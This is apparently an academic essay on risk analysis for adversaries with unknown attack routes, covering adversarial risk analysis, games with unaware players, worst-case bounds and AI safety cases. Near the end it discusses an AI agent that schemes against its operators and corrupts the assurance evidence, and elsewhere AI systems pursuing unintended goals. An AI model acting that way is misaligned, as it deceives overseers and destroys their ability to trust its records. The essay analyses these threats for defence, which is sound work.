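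Adversarial risk analysis keeps the attacker's decision problem but treats its inputs as uncertain. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Write out the decision as the attacker would see it: the available attacks, the chance that each succeeds against a given defense, and the value of success and failure.
2. Replace every quantity the defender does not know with a probability distribution.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, and find the best attack for an attacker with those values.
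4. Repeat the draw thousands of times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the probability that the attacker will choose it.
5. Do this for each defense, and choose the defense with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, the probability of attack a after defense d is

p(a | d) = P[ Ψ(d, a) ≥ Ψ(d, x) for every x in 𝒜 ]

where 𝒜 is the set of attacks open to the attacker and Ψ is the attacker's expected utility, which is random because the defender is unsure of it.

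Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with a government that must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, while terrorists decide whether to hijack one. The government believes with probability 0.8 that it faces attackers who can reason about its own decision. Otherwise it faces a group about which it knows less, and which expects marshals with a probability of about 75%. In 10,000 draws, hijacking was the best choice for 84% of simulated attackers of the reasoning kind and for 39% of the others. The probability of an attempt is therefore

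0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75

On a utility scale from 0 to 100, marshals then score 74.0 and doing without them scores 45.9.

Experts still supply judgments here, but about the attackers' aims and beliefs, from which the model derives the attackers' choice. This partly answers Brown and Cox's complaint that a single expert probability hides the attacker's decision rule. But those beliefs depend on further beliefs. Whether terrorists hijack depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on how they think the government reasons about them. Rios and Rios Insua model each further level of belief for as long as the defender has information about it. They then use a deliberately uninformative distribution for the last level and check whether the recommendation is sensitive to it.

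Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three kinds, a division they take from Merrick and Parnell:

- *Aleatory uncertainty* is about what happens once both sides have chosen. A hijacking may fail even on a flight without marshals.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is about the opponent's values, beliefs and resources.
- *Concept uncertainty* is about how the opponent reaches a decision. It may calculate an equilibrium, respond to a guess about the defender, or simply follow habit.

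The defender can handle concept uncertainty by mixing several models of the opponent. Suppose two thirds of the attackers in the three-route example pick the best listed route and one third stick to habit even after a fix, with 60% of those using A and 40% using B. Fixing A then lowers the risk on listed routes from 1.87% to 0.82% per attempt, because the first group moves to B while most of the second group keeps trying A.

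Another example from Rios and Rios Insua shows the gain over fixed probabilities most clearly. A defender has split its resources equally between two sites, and an attacker can strike only one. The probability that an attack on a site fails equals that site's share of the resources. The attacker does not know the split but sees any resources the defender moves. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates the protection at Site 1.

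In the simulation, the defender does best by moving 15% of its total resources from Site 1 to Site 2, which leaves Site 1 with 35% and Site 2 with 65%. The attacker then strikes Site 2 with probability 0.94, and its chance of success falls from 50% to about 37%. If the defender moves the same 15% the other way, the predicted target becomes Site 1, which the attacker strikes with probability 0.59, and its chance of success is about 47%.

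The better of these results depends on the attacker staying misinformed. An attacker who learned the true split of 35% and 65% would strike Site 1 and succeed 65% of the time. With an even split, the best choice when both sides know everything, the attacker succeeds half the time whatever it knows. So if part of the protection comes from the attacker's mistakes, a risk estimate from adversarial risk analysis may pass the test of substitution but fail the test of disclosure.

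### Where the attacker's options end

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simplified version of a real case, a Spanish document-management firm with 60 employees. A competitor chooses how many times, from 0 to 30, to try to flood the firm's online service with traffic so that customers leave. Each attempt costs about €800 and carries a 0.2% chance of detection, which would cost the competitor about €2.4 million. The competitor can gain at most the firm's market share, worth €1.5 million.

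The firm can buy protection that absorbs hostile traffic. Without any, the simulated competitor always attacks, making between 18 and 30 attempts, about 28 on average. Protection that absorbs 10 gigabits per second cuts the average to about 21. With the largest package, which absorbs a terabit per second, the competitor makes no attempts in any of the 1,000 simulations. The firm's best portfolio includes that package, along with a firewall, an anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance.

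The competitor still has its motive, though, because customers would leave just as readily if somebody took the service down by other means. Rios Insua and colleagues remark that attackers whose attack has been blocked usually move to another target "or try other disruption methods". They also name several kinds of attack that they left out, including insiders, abuse of access privileges and advanced persistent threats (long, stealthy intrusions). The modeled competitor can choose only how many flooding attacks to launch, so the probability of 1.000 for "no attack" applies only to flooding attacks.

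Those omissions are known, so an analyst could add them to the competitor's options, but the method can't include an attack that nobody can name. In Banks and colleagues' procedure, the defender first determines which actions the attacker may take, and every later step uses that set. In the models of Rios and Rios Insua, both sides' options stay the same however many levels of reasoning the analyst adds. The probabilities of the attacker's listed options always sum to 1, so an unlisted route gets no probability.

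Learning from past attacks does not help either. For an opponent who follows habit, Banks and colleagues estimate the probability of each action from the number of times the opponent has taken it, plus a prior weight:

π(aᵢ) = (αᵢ + xᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the count for action i and αᵢ is its prior weight. An action outside the set has neither, so its probability stays zero no matter how many observations the defender collects.

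Concept uncertainty covers the ways an analyst can misunderstand how attackers choose from the list, but the list itself stays fixed. In the three-route example, a defender who fixed both A and B would predict a risk of 0.1% per attempt. If 30% of attackers use the unlisted route, the actual risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 6.07%, about sixty times higher. Before any fix, the same model's estimate would have been too low by a factor of less than four. The estimate becomes less accurate as defenses against the listed routes improve.

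### Moves that a player cannot describe

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, dropped the assumption that every player knows every move. They start with a small game in which the first player can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If the first player continues, the second player chooses between two moves. One gives the first player 2 and the second player 3, and the other gives them 0 and 2.

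If both players know all this, the first player continues, because the second player will choose the move with a payoff of 3. If the first player has no idea that this move exists, it expects to get 0 by continuing, so it stops. Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept, does not help here because it requires that no player would want to change strategy after learning what the others will do, and the first player cannot consider a strategy that contains a move it has never thought of.

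Players may also be unsure what others know. Suppose the first player knows both moves but thinks there is a probability p that the second player has overlooked the better one. Continuing is then worth 2(1 − p) to the first player, which is more than stopping is worth only when p is below one half.

Halpern and Rêgo represent such situations with a collection of games instead of a single one. One, the modeler's game, contains every move the players can actually make. The others describe the situation as a player might see it. At each point where a player moves, a function specifies which of these games that player believes is being played.

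The solution is a *generalized Nash equilibrium*. It assigns a strategy to every pair (i, G), where i is a player and G is a game that i might take to be the real one. Each strategy must be a best response within G:

EU(i, G) under σ* ≥ EU(i, G) under any other strategy for (i, G), with the rest of σ* unchanged

EU is expected utility and σ* is the full set of strategies. When a player discovers a new move, it passes from one game to another, and the theory treats that player as a different one from then on. Halpern and Rêgo argue that this is right because the player could not prepare for the discovery and cannot change its earlier moves afterwards.

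They prove that every such game has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium. The proof combines all the games in the collection into one ordinary game, which starts with a chance move that selects which of them is played. Each pair (i, G) becomes a separate player, who receives a payoff only if G is selected. This larger game has an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and its equilibria correspond one to one with the generalized equilibria of the original game.

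So far, players who lack a move do not know that they lack it. To cover players who suspect that something is missing, Halpern and Rêgo add *virtual moves*. A virtual move in a player's view of the game stands for an action that the player cannot describe but believes somebody can take. The player can attribute several virtual moves to one opponent, at different points in the game, and some to itself. What follows a virtual move need not match anything in the real game, and the player may be wrong that such an action exists. The existence theorem holds for these games too.

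Their example is a war in which one side suspects that the enemy has a technology it cannot imagine. That side may sue for peace because of the suspicion alone, without having to say what the technology is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting on is worth 10 if the enemy lacks the technology and −50 if the enemy has it, and that peace is worth 0. If the probability that the enemy has it is p, fighting on has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 50p, so peace is better once p exceeds one in six.

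It does have to supply the −50. If it thought its payoff from facing the weapon would be only −20, it would fight on until p reached one in three. Halpern and Rêgo let a player who has no idea what follows a virtual move state what it believes the payoffs to be. They compare this with a chess program, which looks ahead a limited number of moves and then scores the position it has reached. The comparison makes the payoffs assigned to a virtual move seem somewhat more reliable than they are, because a programmer can check a chess program's scores against thousands of finished games, while a defender has few or no comparable games to learn from.

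The existence theorem does not help with this, because it guarantees a consistent solution for any payoffs a player assigns, including unreasonable ones. A risk analyst also cannot write down the modeler's game, because that requires knowing every move. An analyst with an incomplete list is in the position of a player and can solve only the game as they believe it to be, including its virtual moves.

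Changes in awareness also weaken deterrence. Some equilibria depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. One traditional defense of such equilibria is to imagine that the player hands the game over to a computer program it cannot alter. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that this defense fails when players can discover moves, because a player who discovers one will want to write a new program. They therefore extend sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires a best response at every point in the game, even those nobody expects to reach. Suppose an AI company threatens to shut down a service after any breach. If it made that policy with the listed routes in mind, an attacker with a new route has reason to doubt that the company will carry out the threat.

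### A virtual move in the three-route example

The defenders in the three-route example can add a virtual move to their model to represent an attack by some route they have not thought of. The attackers do not know this route either until they find it, so it starts as a virtual move for them too. Halpern and Rêgo allow for this, since a player may expect to become aware of new moves and take active steps to learn about them, which here means searching.

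Let c be the cost of a search and s the chance that it succeeds. As before, u is the success rate of the unlisted route. Write l for the success rate of the best listed route (the m of the earlier formula) and V for the value of the prize. An attacker who does not search expects to gain lV. One who searches gets uV if the search succeeds and falls back on lV if it fails, which is worth

s·u·V + (1 − s)·l·V − c

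Searching is the better choice when this exceeds lV, which simplifies to

s(u − l)V > c

If s = 0.5 and V = $100,000, a search is worth up to 0.5 × 0.18 × $100,000 = $9,000 while route A is open and l is 2%. After the fix to A, the best listed route is B at 1%, and a search is worth up to 0.5 × 0.19 × $100,000 = $9,500. Attackers whose search would cost between $9,000 and $9,500 start searching after the fix because it makes their best listed option worse, even though the unlisted route is no better than before.

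The size of this effect depends on how many attackers have search costs in that range. Suppose search costs are spread evenly from zero to $15,000. Before the fix, 60% of attackers search and half of them succeed, so the share f who use the unlisted route is 0.3, as in the earlier example. After the fix, 63.3% search and f is 0.317. The risk per attempt falls from 7.4% to 7.0%, but it would have fallen to 6.7% if no additional attackers had searched. The additional searching cancels almost half the benefit of the fix, and a fixed catch-all probability could not reproduce this effect.

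The fix does not backfire here. For that, f would have to reach 0.337, and 7.4% of all attackers would need to have search costs within that $500 range. An even spread puts only 3.3% there. More generally, if C is the highest search cost and costs are evenly spread, then f = s²(u − l)V / C as long as some attackers still find searching too expensive. The risk is

R = l + f(u − l)

and its rate of change as l changes is 1 − 2f. Making the best listed route slightly worse therefore raises the total risk only if more than half of all attackers already use the unlisted one.

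When attackers resemble one another, the fix can raise the risk several times over. Suppose they all face a search cost of $9,200. Before the fix, none of them searches, and the risk per attempt is 2%. After it, they all search and half of the searches succeed, so the risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%. Human attackers are unlikely to all start searching at once, because their costs vary, but copies of one AI model could do so after a small change in the defenses. For an AI system pursuing an unintended goal, V and c would represent the importance of the goal to the system and the effort of the search, and nobody has a figure for either.

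The search condition also lets defenders compare measures against a route they cannot name. If they could double every attacker's search costs, for instance by suspending accounts that probe the system, only 30% of attackers would search while A was open. Then f would be 0.15 and the risk would be 4.7%, even if neither listed route were repaired. This would reduce the risk much more than fixing A does.

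Lower search costs have the opposite effect. If AI tools cut these costs to a tenth, every attacker in the example searches, f rises to 0.5 and the risk before any fix is 11%. Even this may be too low, because attackers can then also search for longer, which raises s. The model therefore passes the test of effort, as long as the analyst revises the costs as AI tools improve.

### What the virtual move's payoff rests on

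The probability of an unlisted attack now responds to defenses and to search costs. But somebody still had to choose the 20% success rate of a route that nobody has seen. The table shows what happens when that judgment changes and everything else stays the same:

| Judged value of u | f before the fix | Risk before | Risk after | Benefit of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.9 points |
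| 20% | 0.30 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 26.0% | 25.5% | 0.5 points |

The risk before the fix varies by a factor of twelve, while the benefit of the fix varies only by a factor of about two. In this example, the model is far better at estimating the value of repairing A than at estimating the total risk. A company could use it to decide whether to pay for the repair, but a regulator could not use it to check total risk against a limit, because the result would depend almost entirely on the value chosen for u.

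Attackers also have beliefs about u, which may differ from the defender's. They decide whether to search based on what they expect to find, but the damage depends on what is actually there. A defender can treat the attackers' estimates of s and u as epistemic uncertainty and draw them from distributions, as in adversarial risk analysis. But if the defender publishes a risk estimate with a high value for u, attackers would learn that searching is worthwhile. The estimate passes the disclosure test only if the defender already assumes that attackers believe the published value.

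War games and red teams can inform the judgment. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) discusses war games, in which participants play out a conflict under set rules, and red teams, whose members try to think like the adversary. Both can reveal tactics that the defenders missed, and war games also give some idea of how hard an attack would be. But war games do not directly provide the probability of a scenario or an outcome, and each one typically follows only one of many possible courses of events.

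When an exercise reveals a new route, the defenders can add it to the list. They must then decide what value to give the virtual move, which no longer covers that route. The discovery might mean that fewer good routes remain, or that the system has more vulnerabilities than anyone thought. The theory does not settle which is true. Halpern and Rêgo considered requiring some consistency between a player's strategies before and after a discovery, but found no requirement that they believed should hold in all games. They also see no reason why a player who becomes aware of a new possibility should immediately know how likely it is.

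If defenders see no attack by an unlisted route, u may be low, searching may take too many resources, or attacks may have gone unnoticed. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, study a related problem in which attackers misjudge the payoffs of a game but everyone knows which targets exist. They look for equilibria in which each player's strategy is best in its own view of the game and the other players behave as that view predicts, so no player has a reason to doubt their view. A defender with an incomplete list can be in the same position, because everything the defender observes agrees with the list as long as successful attacks by the unlisted route stay hidden.

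None of these papers compares its predictions with a record of what real attackers did. Kouam and Rass test their method on graphs of real systems, but they represent the intruder with a mathematical model. In the Spanish case, Rios Insua and colleagues derive the competitor's behavior from simulation and expert judgment. Banks and colleagues cite evidence from behavioral economics that people do not act as game theory prescribes, and experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond "she thinks that I think", except in highly structured games such as chess. This evidence supports including concept uncertainty, but it does not show how attackers behave when they can look for moves that nobody has told them about.

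Allodi and Massacci found a link between software updates and new exploits, which is the closest thing to a check. The search condition predicts such a link, because an update that disables a working exploit gives attackers a reason to look for another. But the link does not provide values for s, u or V.

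## Worst-case bounds when attack probabilities are unknown

Defenders who cannot estimate the probability of an attack may still be able to say which probabilities are possible and plan for the worst of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research must bound worst-case outcomes in this way, because good average performance can hide rare, severe failures and systems face partly adversarial conditions.

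### Choosing the smallest worst case

In robust optimization, the defender takes an uncertainty set U of possible values z for the unknown quantity and looks for the defense d that achieves

min over d of [ max over z in U of L(d, z) ]

where L is the expected loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1973 proposal by Soyster. The formula looks like the one for the sequential game, but the maximum is now over the unknown quantity instead of the attacker's moves. The defender therefore needs no theory of what the attacker wants.

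Brown and Cox did not carry out this calculation for their two-plan example, but their figures give these expected deaths:

| Defense | Attacker learns nothing useful | Can check the 60% plan | Can check both plans | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy on the 60% plan | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Heavy on the 30% plan | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

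Light protection of both plans has the smallest worst case, but if the attacker learns nothing useful, 60,000 more people die than with heavy protection of the 60% plan.

In the three-route example, the unknown quantity is f, the share of attackers who use the unlisted route. Suppose the operators know only that f lies between 0.1 and 0.6. They have the resources either to fix route A or to halve f by suspending accounts that probe the system, but not both.

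| Measure | Risk per attempt at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Fix A, with f unchanged | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| Suspend probing accounts | 2.9% | 7.4% |

For every value of f in the range, suspending accounts is at least as good as fixing A, so the operators can choose between the two without knowing f. They still cannot say whether the current risk is closer to 4% or 13%.

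A wider uncertainty set gives more protection and a higher bound. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) describe sets with a "budget of uncertainty", which limits the total deviation of the unknown quantities from their expected values. They tested three kinds of robust portfolio on ten assets with 300 past monthly returns. An exact method that took the historical data as the true distribution had only a small advantage over the two better kinds. When they changed each return at random by up to 2%, one of the robust portfolios always beat the exact method.

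This is good evidence that planning for the worst case need not be very costly. But it comes from a portfolio exposed to market noise, and attackers deliberately look for the weakest point. A budget that allows for only a few defenses failing at once is unsafe if a single technique gets an attacker past most of them.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe sets that contain every probability distribution close to the historical record. These sets shrink as data accumulate, so one built from records of past attacks may exclude the value f takes after the next fix.

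### Counting doubt as certain failure

Software engineers arrived at another worst-case bound through a dispute about a nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s, the emergency shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the plant had a separate hardware system, and regulators accepted the weaker figure. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people who were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

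Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most p, and will say nothing more. Many probability distributions fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts all of the confidence at exactly p and all of the doubt at 1, where failure is certain. The assessor's overall probability of failure is therefore at most

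x + (1 − x)p

In the three-route example, a failure is a successful attack on the AI service. If the assessor is 95% confident that at most 2% of attempts succeed, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%.

The bound already assumes that every attempt succeeds in the 5% case where the claim is wrong, so attackers cannot make that case worse by finding a better route or searching more.

This protection depends on which event the assessor is uncertain about. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a good unlisted route exists and a 25% chance that attackers find it if it does, so x = 5%. If searching becomes so easy that attackers are sure to find any such route, x should rise to 20% and the bound to 21.6%. An assessor who had counted the route's existence as failure, whether or not attackers find it, would have started with a bound of 21.6% and would not need to revise it.

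The bound also applies only to the risk averaged over the assessor's beliefs, so the true risk can exceed it. In the example, the assessor gave a 5% chance to the claim being wrong, and it is wrong because the unlisted route exists. With f = 0.3, the true risk is 7.4%, above the bound of 6.9%. If assessors judged many services this way and their doubts were well founded, the average risk across those services would stay within the bound, but the risk of any one service might not.

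Every attempt on the service shares the same doubt, so a calculation for several attempts should count it only once. For ten attempts, independent of one another if the claim is true, the worst-case chance of at least one success is

0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 22%

Treating 6.9% as a separate risk on each attempt would give 51%. Bishop and colleagues warn against this because each quantity needs its own worst case. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) likewise call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". Beliefs that are pessimistic for one prediction may not be for another.

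### The price of the bound, and where x comes from

The bound can never be lower than x, the probability that the expert's belief is wrong. An expert who believes the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that belief to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that the bound is too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone.

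Tests without a failure lower the bound quickly. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most 5 times in 10,000 demands, the initial bound is about 105 in 10,000. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound is 5.7 in 10,000. It never drops below 5 in 10,000 unless the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults.

These results require tests that are statistically representative of operational use, and attackers determine that use. If 50 test attacks on the AI service all failed, the same calculation would lower its bound from 6.9% to about 2.04%. But if the testers tried only routes A and B, the tests provide no evidence about the third route, and the true risk is still 7.4%.

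An assessor can also tighten the bound by stating more beliefs. Salako and Muhammad work out the worst case when the assessor gives a probability for each of several ranges. Suppose the assessor of the AI service splits the 5% doubt into a 4% chance that the success rate is between 2% and 20% and a 1% chance that it is higher. The bound becomes

0.95 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% + 0.01 × 100% = 3.7%

An assumption about how good an unlisted route could be lowers the original bound by almost half. If the assessor has no basis for that assumption, attackers can exploit the error.

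The same is true of x itself. At these values, one more percentage point of doubt adds almost a full point to the bound, as much as doubling route B's success rate from 1% to 2% would if B were the best listed route. Experts can supply x through a completeness adjustment, but the formula provides no way to check it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes experiments to test a theory of certification that starts from confidence that software has no faults. A similar test of confidence that no unlisted routes exist would have to account for attackers who keep searching after the assessment is finished, whereas software faults don't change while engineers look for them.

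### Bounds in AI safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that its system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a worst-case rule called the "sum of doubts" to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. Under this rule, if a conclusion follows from several claims together, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims. This bound holds whether or not the claims are independent, although the paper lists independence among the rule's assumptions.

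The conclusion under examination was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This required monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer to shut the model down within one more. Illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in these three claims leave doubts of 40%, 10% and 20%, which add up to 70%. Adding the doubts about the reasoning that links the claims brought the total above 100%, which left no guaranteed confidence in the conclusion. To guarantee 95% confidence, each of the seven probabilities in the argument would have to be about 99.3%.

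Results like this one are a fair objection to worst-case bounds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises the same difficulty for layered safeguards around AI agents, where a valid bound may be too conservative to certify a system that meets its target. A loose bound, like an estimate from a virtual move, can still rank defenses but is of little use for checking total risk against a limit. If the bound is 12.8% and the limit is 10%, the system may be unsafe, or the analyst may know too little to give a tighter bound.

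*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) derives tighter bounds from test results. Developers sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an AI agent at each one from a prepared state. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, these results do not rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone, which would make the chance of passing all four in a row about 0.006%.

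If the agent must start over after every failure, a run of four successes could begin at any of 166 points in a campaign of 169 attempts. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most 166 × 0.006%, or about 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support a 1% bound for only 10 attempts. The bound depends on the number of attempts, so it accounts for an attacker's effort on the listed sequence of steps.

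It covers only that sequence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that no alternative route exists and that the agent cannot skip a milestone. They also assume that success rates in deployment are no higher than in testing after every possible history, which they say the test does not check. Capping the average rate is not enough, because success at one milestone can be correlated with success at the next. If a hidden condition holds in 10% of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise, an agent completes a two-milestone task 10% of the time, not the 1% obtained by multiplying the two average rates.

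*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound on the probability of harm that a guardrail could calculate before each action of an AI system. For each of many theories of how the world works, the guardrail multiplies the theory's probability, given the data so far, by the chance of harm the theory predicts. It then uses the harm prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 30%. The second has the largest product, so the guardrail assumes a 10% risk, while the weighted average of the three predictions is 4.7%.

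With enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true risk, provided the true theory was among those considered and started with a probability above zero. That condition fails if an unlisted attack route is missing from all of the theories.

### When the truth lies outside the set

An attacker who can act outside the uncertainty set defeats any guarantee that rests on it. Defenders can respond by combining the two methods and counting everything outside the set as certain failure. If the operators in the three-route example have 5% doubt that their range for f and their 20% success rate for the unlisted route cover the truth, the bound becomes

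0.05 + 0.95 × 12.8% = 17.2%

Expressing the gap as 5% gives others a number to challenge, but somebody has to justify that number. Barrett and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with new types of attack. A developer who cannot test for such attacks can monitor for them after release, but must then assess how much doubt remains about the monitoring, even though nobody can describe the hazards it might miss. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning a system's ability to withstand unforeseen attacks.

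The choice of set is also a judgment, and it can decide whether a developer passes. Under a 10% limit, a developer would fail if the range for f ended at 0.6 and pass if it ended at 0.44. Defenders of the method can reply that a single value of f hides at least as much judgment, and that experts who disagree about the value may still agree on a range. That reply is fair when someone other than the developer sets the range. Planning for the worst case also reflects caution. Kuhn and colleagues link it to ambiguity aversion, the common preference for known odds over unknown ones. A regulator is entitled to that preference but should state it.

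### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle rejected probability for decisions of this kind. Derbyshire (2026) argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that risk analysts should use Shackle's alternative. A decision-maker scores how surprising each outcome would be, given how the world looks today, from zero (perfectly possible) to a maximum such as 10 (astonishing). Everything the analysis leaves out goes into a "residual hypothesis", which gets its own score.

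Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category serves a similar purpose, but it needs a probability, and nobody knows how large that should be. If it is too small, analysts who discover new scenarios have to take probability away from the ones they already listed. Surprise scores avoid this because they do not have to add up to a fixed total. The operators of the AI service could give route A a score of 0, route B a 1 and the residual a 3. When they discovered the third route, they could give it a 0 without changing the other scores.

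The decision-maker compares the most striking good and bad outcomes instead of expected values, weighing the stakes of each against how surprising it would be. This may help a team take an unlisted route seriously before it has any data. But a surprise score of 3 cannot be multiplied by a damage figure or compared with a regulator's limit, and Derbyshire describes the scale as entirely subjective. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Derbyshire warns that narrow limits leave analysts open to surprises, while very broad ones make the analysis lose credibility with policymakers.

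### The four tests

To account for substitution, the range for f must include the values f could take after a fix. If fixing route A raises the upper end from 0.6 to 0.7, the worst case rises from 12.8% to 14.3%. In the doubt formula, fixing A lowers p, the success rate of the best listed route, from 2% to 1%, and the bound appears to fall from 6.9% to 5.95%. But the assessor has to reconsider x whenever p gets smaller, because an unlisted route that succeeds in 1.5% of attempts is consistent with a claim of 2% but contradicts a claim of 1%.

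A fixed range also fails the test of effort. If attackers whose f was 0.6 doubled their searching, f would rise to 0.84 and the risk to 17.1%. Doubt about whether a route exists does not depend on searching, so a bound built on it passes both this test and the disclosure test. Light protection of both plans in Brown and Cox's example also passes the disclosure test, because expected deaths stay at or below 144,000 even if the attacker knows exactly what the defender has done.

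A traced sample in which 70% of attempts used an unlisted route would suggest that the range for f was too narrow, and repeated successes by such a route would discredit a claim of 2%. A record that shows no attacks is weaker evidence, because attacks may have gone unnoticed, and an AI system that works against its operators may be able to corrupt the record. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) studied the risk that an AI agent schemes against a fictional robotics company that wants it to write code for its products. They found that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can themselves be a route to harm. In such a case, the agent could influence the evidence that the company uses to set x.

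## Limits that apply to every route, listed or not

An uncertainty set protects defenders only if it contains the truth. Some bounds require less knowledge of the attacker because they rest on a condition that every route must meet. For example, nobody can build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the chance that a group detonates one cannot exceed the chance that it obtains either material, whatever route it takes.

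In symbols, if a harm H cannot happen unless condition C holds, then

P(H) ≤ P(C)

A bound of this kind is called a *route-independent limit*. Analysts can use one without listing the routes, but they need an argument that no route avoids C. The limit also applies only to H. A group that cannot get plutonium may still make a "dirty bomb" with radioactive material from a hospital, so controls on plutonium limit nuclear explosions but not radiological attacks in general.

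### A shared step in the three-route example

Suppose the operators of the AI service send all outgoing data through a checkpoint, and no method of attack gets confidential data past it more than 3% of the time. The risk per attempt is then at most 3%, whatever f is. The unlisted route, which used to succeed in 20% of attempts, now has to pass the checkpoint too.

The limit has to hold for the attackers' best method. Suppose the operators had instead measured an average. Nine in ten attackers use a method that gets past the checkpoint 1% of the time, and the rest use one that works 21% of the time:

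0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

The rate is 21% once everyone has learned the better method, so an average over past attempts is not an upper limit on the rate for an adversary who can choose a method.

Attackers may also find a way around the checkpoint. If there is a 10% chance that the step can be avoided altogether, and the operators assume that any way around it always works, the cap becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 3% = 12.7%

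This is Bishop and colleagues' doubt formula, with x as the chance that the step is avoidable. The result is higher than the 7.4% risk the operators faced with f at 0.3 and no checkpoint, although adding a checkpoint has not made the service less safe. If the operators could show that no way around the step would work more than 20% of the time, the cap would be 4.7%.

Most of the 12.7% comes from the doubt. Improving the checkpoint to let through 1% instead of 3% lowers the cap only to 10.9%, while halving the doubt lowers it to about 7.9%. Operators who must meet a 10% limit need to reduce the doubt to 7.2%. They will probably do better by looking for connections that skip the checkpoint than by tuning the checkpoint.

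A cap on each attempt's chance of success also places only a weak limit on the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, attackers who make 23 attempts have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Caps on damage

Operators can limit the damage instead of the probability. If no successful attack can cause more than $100,000 in damage, 100 attempts can cause at most $10 million, even if all succeed. With the 3% cap, the expected loss is at most $300,000, and with the 12.7% cap it is at most $1.27 million.

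A lower damage cap can also reduce searching. In the search model from the discussion of games, attackers sought a prize worth $100,000. If the operators split the data so that one attack can take only $50,000 worth, a search is worth half as much to an attacker. This has the same effect as doubling the cost of a search, so the risk per attempt falls from 7.4% to 4.7%. Expected damage per attempt falls from $7,400 to $2,350, even though no one has found the third route.

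That calculation assumes the attacker's gain equals the victim's loss, which is more realistic for a thief than for a saboteur. The cap also fails if damage spreads beyond what it covers. For example, stolen data that include passwords for other systems can lead to losses that nobody counted when setting the $100,000 cap.

### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

Most computer networks have no single checkpoint that every attack must pass, but defenders can still count how many separate failures an attack would require. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2014) does this for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit before defenders know about them. It pessimistically assumes that nobody can measure which unknown flaws are more likely to exist, so it counts the fewest distinct ones an attacker would need.

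Their model describes a network by its machines, the connections between them, the services that each machine offers to others, and the privileges available on each. They assume that every service reachable over the network has an unknown flaw. To exploit it, the attacker needs a connection to the service and a foothold on the machine where the attack starts. Wang and colleagues join these hypothetical exploits to the known ones in an attack graph. For a target a, they define

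k(a) = min over q in seq(a) of [ number of distinct unknown flaws that q uses ]

where seq(a) is the set of all attack sequences in the graph that lead to a. An attacker with fewer than k distinct unknown flaws cannot reach the target by any sequence in the graph.

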